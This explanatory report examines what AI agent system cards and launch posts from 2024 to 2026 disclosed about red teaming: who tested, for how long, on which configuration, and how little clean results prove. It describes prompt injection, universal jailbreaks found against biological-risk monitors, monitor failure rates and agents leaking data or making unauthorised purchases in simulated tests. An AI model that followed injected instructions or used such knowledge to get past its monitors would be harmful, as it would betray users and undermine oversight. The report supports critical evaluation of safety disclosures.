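# What launch documents for AI agents disclosed about red teaming, 2024 to 2026

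## Agent products, their system cards, and what a testing section can show

An AI agent is a product in which a language model carries out a task by operating software. The model opens a web page or file, examines it, clicks, types or runs a command, then checks the result and chooses the next step. A chatbot built on the same model returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing agents in late 2024 and early 2025.

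Some of these launches came with a system card, a public document in which the developer describes the risks of a model or product, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, showing a pop-up that asks the user to approve a purchase, or banning an account. Cards for agents often have a section on red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards. The value of such a section depends on a few details that are easy to miss.

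The system card grew out of the model card, a short document about one trained model and how to use it responsibly. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that a document about the model alone is not enough because risk arises in the whole system, from data through model to product. They also criticise the lack of a standard for what a card contains. OpenAI uses the title "system card" both for documents about a single product and for documents about a general-purpose model, so it helps to classify cards by subject instead. An agent-specific card covers one agent product with its tools, while a general model card covers the underlying model, whatever products use it.

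### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Anthropic's first agent feature, computer use, let its model Claude use a screen, a cursor and a keyboard. Anthropic explained to developers in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that the model works from screenshots and can use ordinary programs made for people. In a companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, the company argued that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and does little to increase those skills. If so, the added danger comes from what the model can now access.

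The reach of OpenAI's agents grew quickly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser that could order groceries or book a table. Deep research, covered in OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), searched and read the web over many steps and could run code. ChatGPT agent combined the two. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it also had a terminal (a window for typed commands) and "connectors" to outside services such as a user's Google Drive. By September 2026 OpenAI was launching "dots", always-on agents covered in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each dot has its own cloud computer, takes on recurring work, and follows up by email, text message and Slack, often handing parts of the job to other agents.

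A safeguard that works in chat can fail in an agent for several reasons, most obviously because an action may cause harm without producing any objectionable text. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the Operator model on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. A filter for forbidden content would not have blocked the misdirected email.

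A chatbot mostly reads what its user typed, but an agent also reads pages and messages from strangers, any of whom may have written them to influence the agent. The setting can also change while the model stays the same. When OpenAI opened the Operator model to outside developers in March 2025, it added a list of new risks to the system card. Developers could edit the system message (the standing instructions above the user's request), which raised the potential for misuse. They could also run the model outside a browser, on a computer's operating system, where a hijacked agent can do more damage.

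OpenAI tested the two kinds of harm separately. ChatGPT agent answered safely at least 98.8% of the time in every category of OpenAI's standard set of disallowed chat requests. It correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the preceding version of Operator. Because the chat and financial test sets differ in difficulty, the gap between ChatGPT agent's scores on them does not measure how much protection is lost between chat and agent use, but it does show that a chat score cannot substitute for an agent score.

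### The user as attacker and the user as victim

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks into three groups: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. Because the model can make mistakes without an attacker, red teaming mostly concerns harmful requests and hostile websites, which call for different defences.

In a jailbreak, a user who wants harmful help writes an input designed to obtain what the system is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it worse because the user doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and someone else plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The result can be stolen data or a purchase that the user never wanted.

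If an email has hijacked the agent, a confirmation request lets the user see the odd message before it goes out and stop it. But a user who wants the harmful act will click "yes". Checking the user's requests will not catch an attack hidden in the inbox, because "go through my inbox" is a harmless request. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT agent's memory and restricted the terminal's network access to counter prompt injection, but neither step does much about a user with bad intentions.

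A monitor is a separate model or filter that watches an agent's inputs, actions or outputs and can block or pause the agent. Operator had one that paused the agent when the screen appeared to contain a prompt injection. ChatGPT agent had injection filters and also a two-stage monitor for biological weapons risk. A fast classifier picked out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was safe to show. If a test shows that either Operator's monitor or the biological weapons monitor works, that is no evidence that the other does.

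The term "prompt injection" has different meanings across these documents. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 attributed it to "a malicious user", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Three months later, the Operator card used the term for untrusted instructions on the screen, such as those in a malicious website or email. The ChatGPT agent card also uses it in that sense, but gives the name "prompt injection hijacking" to a test in which the user's own message is the attack. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI separates "direct" attacks by users from "indirect" ones through third-party content. From here on, "prompt injection" refers only to the indirect kind, and interpreting a prompt injection score in any card requires checking who the attacker was.

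The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. It means little unless readers know how many attempts were allowed and how they were scored. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Both figures accurately describe the same system. OpenAI's 8.5% rate for GPT-6 Astra on one outside benchmark is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, so it is not comparable to another developer's rate for single attempts.

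### Four things to look for

To judge a testing section, a reader first needs to know who the testers were. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers are paid contractors, and third-party testers work for a body independent of the developer. Independence matters because the developer has an interest in launching the product. Skill matters at least as much. A virologist, for example, can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon but may not know how to hijack a browser.

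Effort comes next, in hours, people or attempts. "Extensive testing" could be an afternoon or half a year.

The tested configuration is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, tools, permissions and interface that the testers attacked. This is the item most likely to mislead a careful reader, since a small change in it can greatly change the result. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work that contained traps, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, produced unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases 18.8% of the time. The rate for the same model was 8.0% when it had written instructions on when to ask the user for approval, which is the default for real users. A card may contain both end-to-end tests, which cover the whole product with every safeguard running, and tests of the bare model, and the two measure different things.

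The last item is what nobody tested. Some gaps are unavoidable. Operator worked on the live internet, so OpenAI advised its outside testers not to prompt it into tasks that could do real harm, and they sometimes built mock websites and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world cases. Such a gap matters little if the developer discloses it. An area the card doesn't mention is harder to interpret, because it may have been tested but not reported.

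An invented example shows what these items do. After the same exercise, a developer might write either "no tester bypassed version V in 40 hours" or "the safeguard cannot be bypassed".

In this vocabulary, the first is close to a scoped conclusion, which claims no more than the tested configuration, testers and effort can support. It gives the effort and the version, but not who the testers were or what they did not try. "Version V" also needs defining, since it may or may not include the monitors. But a reader can see what is missing and ask for it.

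Finding no bypass in 40 hours of testing is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the testers find bypasses at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in 40 hours is e^(−40λ), which stays above 5% as long as λ is below about 0.075, or one bypass every 13 hours. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the result doesn't rule out a safeguard that the same testers would break, on average, about every second working day. The constant rate is a crude assumption, and it probably makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because attackers learn as they go and a method that one person finds can spread to thousands who could never have found it themselves.

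The second sentence covers every version, every attacker and unlimited time, so no amount of red teaming could prove it, though one successful attack would disprove it.

### The launches and their documents

The main launches came with different kinds of documents. Anthropic covered computer use in an addendum to a model card. OpenAI wrote agent-specific cards for Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent, but when it replaced Operator's model with one based on its reasoning model o3, OpenAI (2025) published only an addendum to the general card for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic described its tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent in the Chrome browser, in a blog post about the pilot. Willison (2025) commented on that post on 26 August 2025. For the general release, Anthropic again used a post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is a general card.

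| Date | Product | Type of document |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic computer use (public beta) | Addendum to a model card, with blog posts |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | Agent-specific card |
| 25 February 2025 (date of the card) | OpenAI deep research | Agent-specific card |
| 23 May 2025 | OpenAI o3 Operator | Addendum to a general model card |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI ChatGPT agent | Agent-specific card |
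| August 2025 | Anthropic Claude for Chrome (pilot) | Blog post |
| 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 (model) | General model card |
| 2026 | Anthropic Claude in Chrome (general release) | Blog post |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (model) | General model card |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI dots | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |

October 2025 also brought Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

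OpenAI moved agent testing into its general model cards during 2026. The main text of the GPT-6 Astra card covers tests of how the model handles harmful requests when it can act on them, tests of prompt injection in coding, tool use and computer use, and the simulated office work described above. OpenAI covered Dots, a product with at least as much reach as ChatGPT agent, in an appendix added 26 days after the card first appeared. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards and addenda, none with an agent product in its title.

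Calling this an industry-wide trend would be an overstatement. Anthropic described computer use in a model card addendum as early as 2024, and its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, a general card from October 2025, already included an evaluation of safety in agentic contexts. OpenAI's o3 Operator addendum also predates 2026.

OpenAI still tested the product itself after the move. The appendix on dots reports automated and human red teaming aimed at that product, and for much of the rest it refers back to the tests of GPT-6 Astra. The appendix takes more work to interpret than an agent-specific card, which is about one product, though even there some scores cover only the model. In the dots appendix, some figures come from the model inside the dots software and others from GPT-6 Astra working to a simulated deadline, so readers have to check which configuration was tested for each figure.

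## Who tested the agents, and for how long

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for agents include many figures about testers, such as the number of countries, languages, doctorates and submissions, and sometimes hours. But apart from one study of novices, OpenAI never gave both the number of people and the hours they worked for any exercise that attacked an agent's safeguards. Anthropic gave neither for its red teaming of computer use. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much effort went into testing any of the products, and readers have to work out what each published number counts.

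### Operator and deep research

OpenAI first had staff from its safety, security and product teams attack an Operator model that had no safeguards. They were told to step in before it could do real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards and opened Operator to vetted external testers, who lived in twenty countries and spoke two dozen languages. The acknowledgements list 48 people and two organisations, ScaleAI and Lysios LLC. OpenAI did not publish how many hours the testing took or how many attempts were made. The closest measure of what the red teaming produced is a set of 77 prompt injection attempts from its sessions, which OpenAI used to test Operator's monitor.

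Testers who speak many languages can help find requests that a model refuses in English but may grant in another language. The range of languages is little help in judging whether any of the testers knew how to hijack a browser.

A month later, OpenAI described the testers of deep research only as "groups of external red teamers". The acknowledgements list 33 people and, again, Lysios LLC. Nineteen of the 33 are also on Operator's list, so the two cards together name 62 different people. Returning testers already know how OpenAI's models tend to fail, but they bring fewer new ideas.

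OpenAI did not publish the number of comparisons made in one deep research red teaming campaign, but it can be estimated from the results. Testers ranked answers from several models by safety on requests for risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o 59.2% of the time, plus or minus 3.9 points. Assuming the comparisons were independent, that margin implies about 160 of them if it is one standard error, or about 600 if it is a 95% interval.

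The lists name individual testers but omit who employed them and whether anyone paid them. Torin van den Bulk is on both lists as an individual. According to *OpenAI*, a case study by the security consultancy ControlPlane, he works for the firm and tested GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and deep research. Neither card names ControlPlane among the organisations. The case study is marketing, so its claims about the firm's influence on OpenAI's decisions deserve some caution, but there is little reason to doubt that he works there. ControlPlane also cites OpenAI's figure of over 100 external testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o, a chat model. That is about twice the number of individuals named for Operator, though counting the staff of ScaleAI and Lysios could narrow the gap.

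### ChatGPT agent

Human red teaming of ChatGPT agent covered two areas, biological risk and prompt injection, and OpenAI described the biological work in far more detail.

Sixteen members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network tried to get past the agent's biological safeguards. Each had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had already red-teamed OpenAI's reasoning models for biosafety. OpenAI asked each tester to choose a scoring guide for a realistic weapons-related task and get the highest score they could. They made 179 submissions. Testers thought the agent's behaviour was unsafe in 110 of them. In the other 69, they thought it was safe but wanted OpenAI to review it, including 25 in which they complained that the agent had been too cautious.

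Sixteen of the 179 submissions (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The attack success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because testers sent in a submission only when they believed they had found something, which leaves out failed attempts. A single submission could also contain several conversations. If the 16 successes came out of 2,000 attempts, for example, the rate would be 0.8%. OpenAI also didn't say how many submissions were real breaches. It fixed some of the problems and decided on review that other submissions contained only permitted content.

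At least 94 of the 110 submissions that specialist testers called unsafe fell below OpenAI's thresholds, since only 16 submissions met them. The specialists may have applied a stricter standard, or flagged answers that were unsafe but too vague to be of much use. Outsiders can't tell, because the thresholds are internal.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested the biological safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, meaning ways past some but not all layers of defence. The number of testers is missing, so the total effort is unclear. Forty hours could be one person working half-time for two weeks or five people working for a day each. If the 40 hours measure elapsed time and several people worked at once, the total effort was several times larger.

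Some of the experts in the card were testing how much dangerous help the agent could give if its safeguards failed. They worked with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer rather than refuse. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent about 10 hours with it, and seven other specialists spent three to five hours each. Their hours are not evidence that the safeguards hold, because they were not trying to break them.

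| Testers of ChatGPT agent | Effort stated | Result stated | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety PhDs from the Red Teaming Network | 179 submissions, no hours | 16 submissions above internal thresholds | Attack the biological safeguards |
| FAR.AI, number of people not stated | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | Attack the biological safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute, number of people not stated | Four rounds, no hours | Seven universal attacks | Attack the biological safeguards |
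| Two SecureBio virologists | About 10 hours | More complete help with multi-part requests than earlier models gave | Measure dangerous capability |
| Seven invited experts | 3 to 5 hours each | Average task success of about 7.7 on a ten-point scale | Measure dangerous capability |
| "Several organizations" in cybersecurity | None | None listed separately | Attack by prompt injection |

The bottom row, on prompt injection, is the weakest, although prompt injection is the danger that most distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. The card contains no names, headcounts or hours for these organisations, or for the internal team that worked with them on attacks meant to steal data. OpenAI said it withheld attack details to avoid providing "a roadmap for future attackers". That is a good reason to keep techniques secret, but not to withhold the number of testers or the length of their work, which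 would be of almost no use to an attacker. OpenAI published some of this information for its biological weapons testing.

A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards against biological misuse once the company decided to treat the launch as "High" capability in biology. The biological part of the card summarizes an internal report on those safeguards. The card mentions no such report on prompt injection.

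### How three exercises became one

The 16 testers had doctorates relevant to biosafety, FAR.AI had 40 hours for its testing, and the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal exploits. The day after the launch, the opening paragraphs of an article on the technology news site VentureBeat wrongly combined these into one red team of "16 PhD security researchers who were given 40 hours" and discovered all seven exploits. Further down the same article, VentureBeat matched each number to the right testers.

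The article also contains smaller errors of the same kind. It describes the 110 submissions as ranging "from prompt injections to biological information extraction attempts", but all of them came from the biological exercise. It also calls the 16 submissions above the thresholds "critical vulnerabilities", although some of them may have been permitted content, according to OpenAI's account.

The merged version is misleading in several ways. Sixteen people working 40 hours each would total 640 hours, a figure with no basis in the card. Seven universal attacks in 40 hours would be about one every six hours. That would be a terrible result for the safeguards, but FAR.AI reported no universal attacks in its 40 hours. The UK institute also had help that an ordinary attacker lacks, since OpenAI let it read the monitors' reasoning and the company's policy text. Readers worried about prompt injection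 would also wrongly believe that 16 security specialists had tested for it.

This card is easy to misread because the number of testers and the number of submissions above the thresholds are both 16, FAR.AI's hours come in the next paragraph, and OpenAI provided no table of exercises.

### Thousands of hours for Atlas

When OpenAI released the Atlas browser, since discontinued, in October 2025, it claimed in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) to have run "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming", "as outlined in the ChatGPT agent system card". The card doesn't give that figure. Excluding the novice study, the hours it does list total between 71 and 95, depending on how long the seven experts worked and whether the virologists spent ten hours each or ten between them. Of these, only FAR.AI's 40 hours were spent attacking safeguards.

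The claim could still be true, because OpenAI gave no hours for the 16 biosafety testers, the UK institute, the cybersecurity organisations or its own staff, and 2,000 hours is only about what one full-time employee works in a year. The total may also include work on Atlas between July and October. But without a breakdown, a user can't tell whether most of that time went into testing for biological weapons risks or for prompt injection, the danger OpenAI was discussing in that passage.

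It is also unclear whether people or programs did the testing in those hours. OpenAI later reported that its internal automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injection attacks, which led to a security update for Atlas's agent. A program may make a handful of attempts in an hour or many thousands, depending on how much computing power the developer uses, so a total that combined program hours with human hours would be meaningless.

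Nine days after the launch, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, nonetheless repeated the number in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025), attributing it to OpenAI. He criticised Atlas and called for security audits by independent researchers, but he did not question the number.

### Anthropic and the government institutes

For computer use, Anthropic reported "rigorous first party and independent third party" red teaming, but did not name the third parties or say how many people took part or for how many hours. Its own safety staff looked for ways to abuse the feature and listed four, including creating accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, none of which they considered imminent. Anthropic gave more detail about its general tests of the new models, which covered fourteen policy areas in six languages, including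 Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog. Like the countries and languages in Operator's card, these figures show how broad the testing was.

Anthropic named three outside bodies that tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind computer use: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, later renamed the AI Security Institute) and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's launch post for computer use also mentioned the two institutes, so a reader could easily conclude that two governments had tested computer use itself.

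US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* does not support that conclusion. It confirms that the institutes' engineers, scientists and subject specialists tested the model before its release on 22 October 2024 and shared their findings with Anthropic beforehand. It lists the areas they tested as biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards, and does not mention computer use among them. The institutes did run the model as an agent, but the tools described in their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) are a command line, a Python interpreter, file editors and a program for analysing software, none of which lets the model view a screen or move a cursor.

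The safeguard tests covered jailbreaks. US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get past the version of the safeguards it tested. The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, lists this work under external red teaming in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. That description is accurate for the model, but someone looking up an agent might reasonably expect tests of what the agent does on a screen.

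The institutes described the limits of their testing more carefully than either developer did. They gave the length of their access only as a "limited period", but they said that more time and resources could lead to firmer conclusions, and that real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

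PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic uses expert human red teamers and enters external "arena-style" challenges to test Claude's later work in the browser. Such contests can attract attackers a developer would not have thought to hire, but the results depend on who takes part and whether the prize justifies a highly skilled attacker's effort.

### What people and hours leave out

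Even a card that fully reported the number of testers and their hours would leave out much of what determines a result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and found that they varied widely. Testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Their rewards included fixed payment, prize money and the satisfaction of contributing to AI safety, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. FAR.AI's two weeks are at the top of that range, which reflects fairly well on OpenAI but also suggests that these exercises are usually short.

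The same review led to an experiment in which Feffer and colleagues rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An attacking program then used each version to generate 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in all, using the same attack method throughout. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and those that defined the harm with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the target both worked better than descriptions in between.

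The attackers were programs, so the size of these effects may not carry over to people, but it would be surprising if human testers ignored their instructions. A successful attack shows a weakness whatever the tester was told, so Feffer and colleagues seem to go too far when they call results uninterpretable without the instructions that produced them. Their claim is closer to the truth for failed attacks, because a reader needs to know what the testers were trying to do. OpenAI summarized the instructions given to the 16 biosafety testers, which is more than it disclosed for the people who tested prompt injection.

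The level of access testers get matters at least as much. An Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that UK AISI had probably received only shallow access to it before release. A tester with shallow access might miss dangerous capabilities that users, with much more time and better methods, would eventually discover. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn down or switch off safety filters. The post inferred UK AISI's level of access from what Anthropic didn't say, so that claim is weaker than the general point about shallow access.

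By 2025 the developers were sharing more. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says it gave CAISI (the successor to US AISI) and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, and credits the work with key findings. OpenAI similarly showed UK AISI the reasoning of its monitors. An hour of testing with this kind of access may be worth many hours without it, a difference that total hours don't reflect.

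The labels in the cards don't fully show how independent the testers were. UK AISI is a government body and clearly a third party, but OpenAI supplied the specific queries on biological risk that the institute used. There are practical reasons for this, since the developer knows which requests its policy forbids and the material is sensitive, but it means the developer chose which dangers the institute would examine. OpenAI did not disclose whether it paid FAR.AI, so readers can't be sure whether FAR.AI was a paid contractor or a third party. A paid firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to soften its criticism of the current product, though payment doesn't make its findings false.

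Almost none of the launch documents disclose how testers divided their hours among risks. Operator's external testers looked for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and those for deep research also covered privacy, forbidden content and several kinds of bad advice. If Operator's testers had worked 1,000 hours in total, they could have spent 50 or 500 of them on prompt injection from hostile websites, and either figure would be consistent with the system card.

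### How much a clean result can rule out

When testers find no problems, how much they tested limits what the result can show. For example, according to ChatGPT agent's system card, OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight.

If an agent fails such a task with probability p, it passes eight in a row with probability (1 − p)⁸. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.31. Eight passes therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. The true rate may be far lower, but eight tests are too few to distinguish a very safe agent from one that leaks data in a quarter of such tasks.

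The 31% limit also applies to the average failure rate if the eight tasks have different rates, because for a given average, the chance of passing all eight is highest when the rates are equal. The limit may not hold for tasks that OpenAI didn't choose. The tests covered the agent's own mistakes, with no attacker involved, so they aren't evidence about prompt injection.

OpenAI reported another perfect score, ten out of ten, for refusing to make high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing or credit based on sensitive personal data. With only ten tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To exclude failure rates above 5%, a developer needs 59 tests without a failure, and to exclude rates above 1%, 299. Automated testing can easily run this many, but testing by hand would be expensive.

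FAR.AI spent 40 hours without finding a full bypass, as in the invented example earlier, so the upper limit on their rate is again about one every 13 hours. By coincidence, FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities also average one every 13 hours. The test therefore can't rule out that full bypasses were as frequent as the partial ones FAR.AI found.

That limit assumes a constant rate, but testers spend their first hours learning how the product behaves, when they have little chance of breaking it. If that took half of FAR.AI's time, only 20 hours were productive and the limit becomes about one bypass every seven hours. Partial findings also build on each other, because someone who knows a way past one layer can concentrate on the next. But testers tend to find the easy weaknesses first, which would make later hours less productive. The timing of FAR.AI's discoveries would help show which effect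 was stronger, but nobody has published it.

More worrying, a determined attacker could spend far longer than 40 hours. OpenAI itself judged that someone trying to cause biological harm would need to probe and use the model for weeks or months. Suppose a full bypass takes 100 hours of work to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same every hour. A 40-hour test would then miss it 67% of the time, while an attacker working full-time for twelve weeks (480 hours) would have a more than 99% chance of finding it.

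OpenAI says a real attacker would probably not get 480 undisturbed hours, because the company bans accounts that seek this kind of material and tries to catch people who return under new ones. It tested this process on two days of red-team traffic, and staff banned the accounts of all the testers active on those days. OpenAI did not publish how many testers were banned or how long each had worked before the ban.

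## Which version of the product was tested

Most of the red teaming in these documents took place while the developer was still changing the model and its safeguards. Testing an early build reveals less about the product customers receive than the same amount of testing on the finished version. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know which model the testers attacked, which safeguards and tools were on, which interface the testers used, and what the developer had told them about the system.

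### What makes up a configuration

The same product name can refer to different models at different times. Operator used a model based on GPT-4o in January 2025 and one based on o3 from May. A model's own name can also cover several versions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so they can differ from the scores it published at launch.

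Safeguards can vary between tests within a single card. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with its production safeguards off, but tested its behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. OpenAI stated both conditions, so readers can tell that the jailbreak scores cover only one layer of defence.

Tools and permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. When ChatGPT agent launched, its terminal could use the network only to fetch images, certain datasets and related information, and its memory was off. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit both restrictions. Turning memory on would give attackers something new to steal, which earlier tests would not cover.

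The interface determines who can give the agent instructions. ChatGPT agent launched without custom developer messages, which are standing instructions from an outside company that builds on a model. OpenAI therefore tested conflicts between a user's message and OpenAI's own system message, but not conflicts involving developer messages. A company that later put the same model into its own product would add a source of instructions that these tests did not cover.

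What testers know affects how to interpret their results. A failure to get past a monitor is stronger evidence that the monitor works if the tester could read its reasoning. If a tester with that access succeeds, most people may still be unable to carry out the attack.

A configuration can also change during a test, as seems to have happened when SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent. While SecureBio was running two sets of biology questions, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower on them than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI disclosed the apparent change. Otherwise, a reader might have concluded that the agent knew less about dangerous pathogens than o3. OpenAI didn't report whether SecureBio repeated the questions once the agent was working normally.

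### ChatGPT agent before launch

The 16 biosafety specialists attacked ChatGPT agent through a pre-deployment version of its web interface, and all their conversations used tools such as web browsing. The model had been through safety training, and early versions of the biological monitors were running. This was close to an end-to-end test, but OpenAI later changed the product, partly because of what the specialists found. It did not report whether they attacked the revised version.

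In a partial check, OpenAI gave challenging prompts from the specialists' campaign to the "release candidate", a version close to the one it would ship, to see how often the model's training was enough to keep its responses safe without the monitors. The model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier model o4-mini. OpenAI tested the monitors separately. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

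A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the monitors miss it. If those failures were independent, dangerous answers would reach the user on about 2.4% of prompts (0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838)).

The model and the monitors probably don't fail independently, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the monitors for the same reason. In the worst case, the monitors would miss everything that got past the model, and 12.1% of requests would get past both. If the layers had different weaknesses, the share could be close to zero. This range is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different test sets. Running the same prompts through the complete release candidate would have measured the share directly, but OpenAI published no such result.

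OpenAI gave less detail about the other tests. It didn't say which version FAR.AI attacked or whether it fixed the three partial vulnerabilities FAR.AI found. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a possible single point of failure. Any change to the monitoring between FAR.AI's test and the launch would therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI also didn't disclose the version, safeguards or tools involved when cybersecurity organisations tested prompt injection.

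### The seven universal attacks

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before ChatGPT agent launched on 17 July. It first attacked o3, which had an earlier set of safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published two months after the launch, describes UK AISI's access in more detail than the card does. The institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" models. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that the institute could attack the others separately, and built custom configurations in response to the institute's findings. It also turned off account bans so that testers could keep working after requests that might have got an ordinary user banned.

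Over four rounds of attack and repair, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. At launch, no results from attacks on the patched version were public.

OpenAI says in the card that its patches worked, but it gives no evidence and doesn't describe how it checked them. It had good reason to check them and probably did, so the seven attacks may not have worked on the launched agent.

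Two other omissions make the number seven hard to interpret. OpenAI counted only attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, so the institute may have found others that worked on o3 but not on the agent. OpenAI also didn't report how many attacks came from each of the four rounds. A falling count would suggest that the safeguards were getting harder to break, while a rising one would suggest that the testers were learning faster than OpenAI could fix the system.

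The attacks still worked after the model and safeguards changed. An attack that works on an early version may well work on a later one, so developers should take it seriously even if the product has since changed. A failed attack on an early version is less informative about the final product, because a new tool or a different model can make new attacks possible.

### What a retest adds

Ideally, testers attack the product, the developer patches it, and the testers attack the patched version and report their results before launch. If there is no second attack, or no report of it, several questions remain unanswered.

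The patch may not work at all, which the developer can check itself by repeating the original attack. A patch may also stop the exact attack but not a slight variation, for example if a monitor has learned to recognise certain wording. Finding variations takes someone who is trying to get through, preferably the person who found the original attack. A fix for one problem can also create another, and finding the new problem requires a wider search. The launched product may differ from the patched version, so the last check has to use the version that customers will get.

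Operator's prompt injection monitor shows why the first two questions need separate answers. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the share that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI didn't say whether it scored the monitor on the same attacks it had used to improve it. If so, the 99% figure mainly shows that the monitor could catch attacks it had already been adjusted for. Scoring it on a fresh set from the same testers would have shown how well it caught new ones.

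UK AISI retested the previous repairs in each new round and kept working after the launch. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August, and the institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the problems were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful content go in or come out without triggering moderation. Testing the monitor alone would have missed these problems because the content never reached it.

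OpenAI also reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack on the full set of monitors required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. This is the best evidence that the repairs worked, although it also implies that universal attacks were still possible. The institute expected the flags to get a real attacker banned, but bans were turned off during its tests, so this expectation was untested. OpenAI didn't report whether anyone had tried the original seven attacks on the launched agent.

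### The case for testing early versions

A developer could reasonably object that early testing makes repair possible. If UK AISI had waited for the finished product, OpenAI would have learned of the seven attacks just before or after the launch, and would have had to either delay or release with known vulnerabilities. Starting early left time for four rounds of testing. Switching off some safeguards also exposed weaknesses in the others that a test of the full product might have missed, and those weaknesses would become dangerous once someone got past the outer safeguards.

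AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with developers as a way to inform governments about AI risks and help companies strengthen their systems. Neither aim amounts to certifying that a particular release is safe.

Requiring a test of the launched version would also be hard in practice, because the product may change again soon after release. OpenAI can update its monitors within a day, and no outside tester could examine every update.

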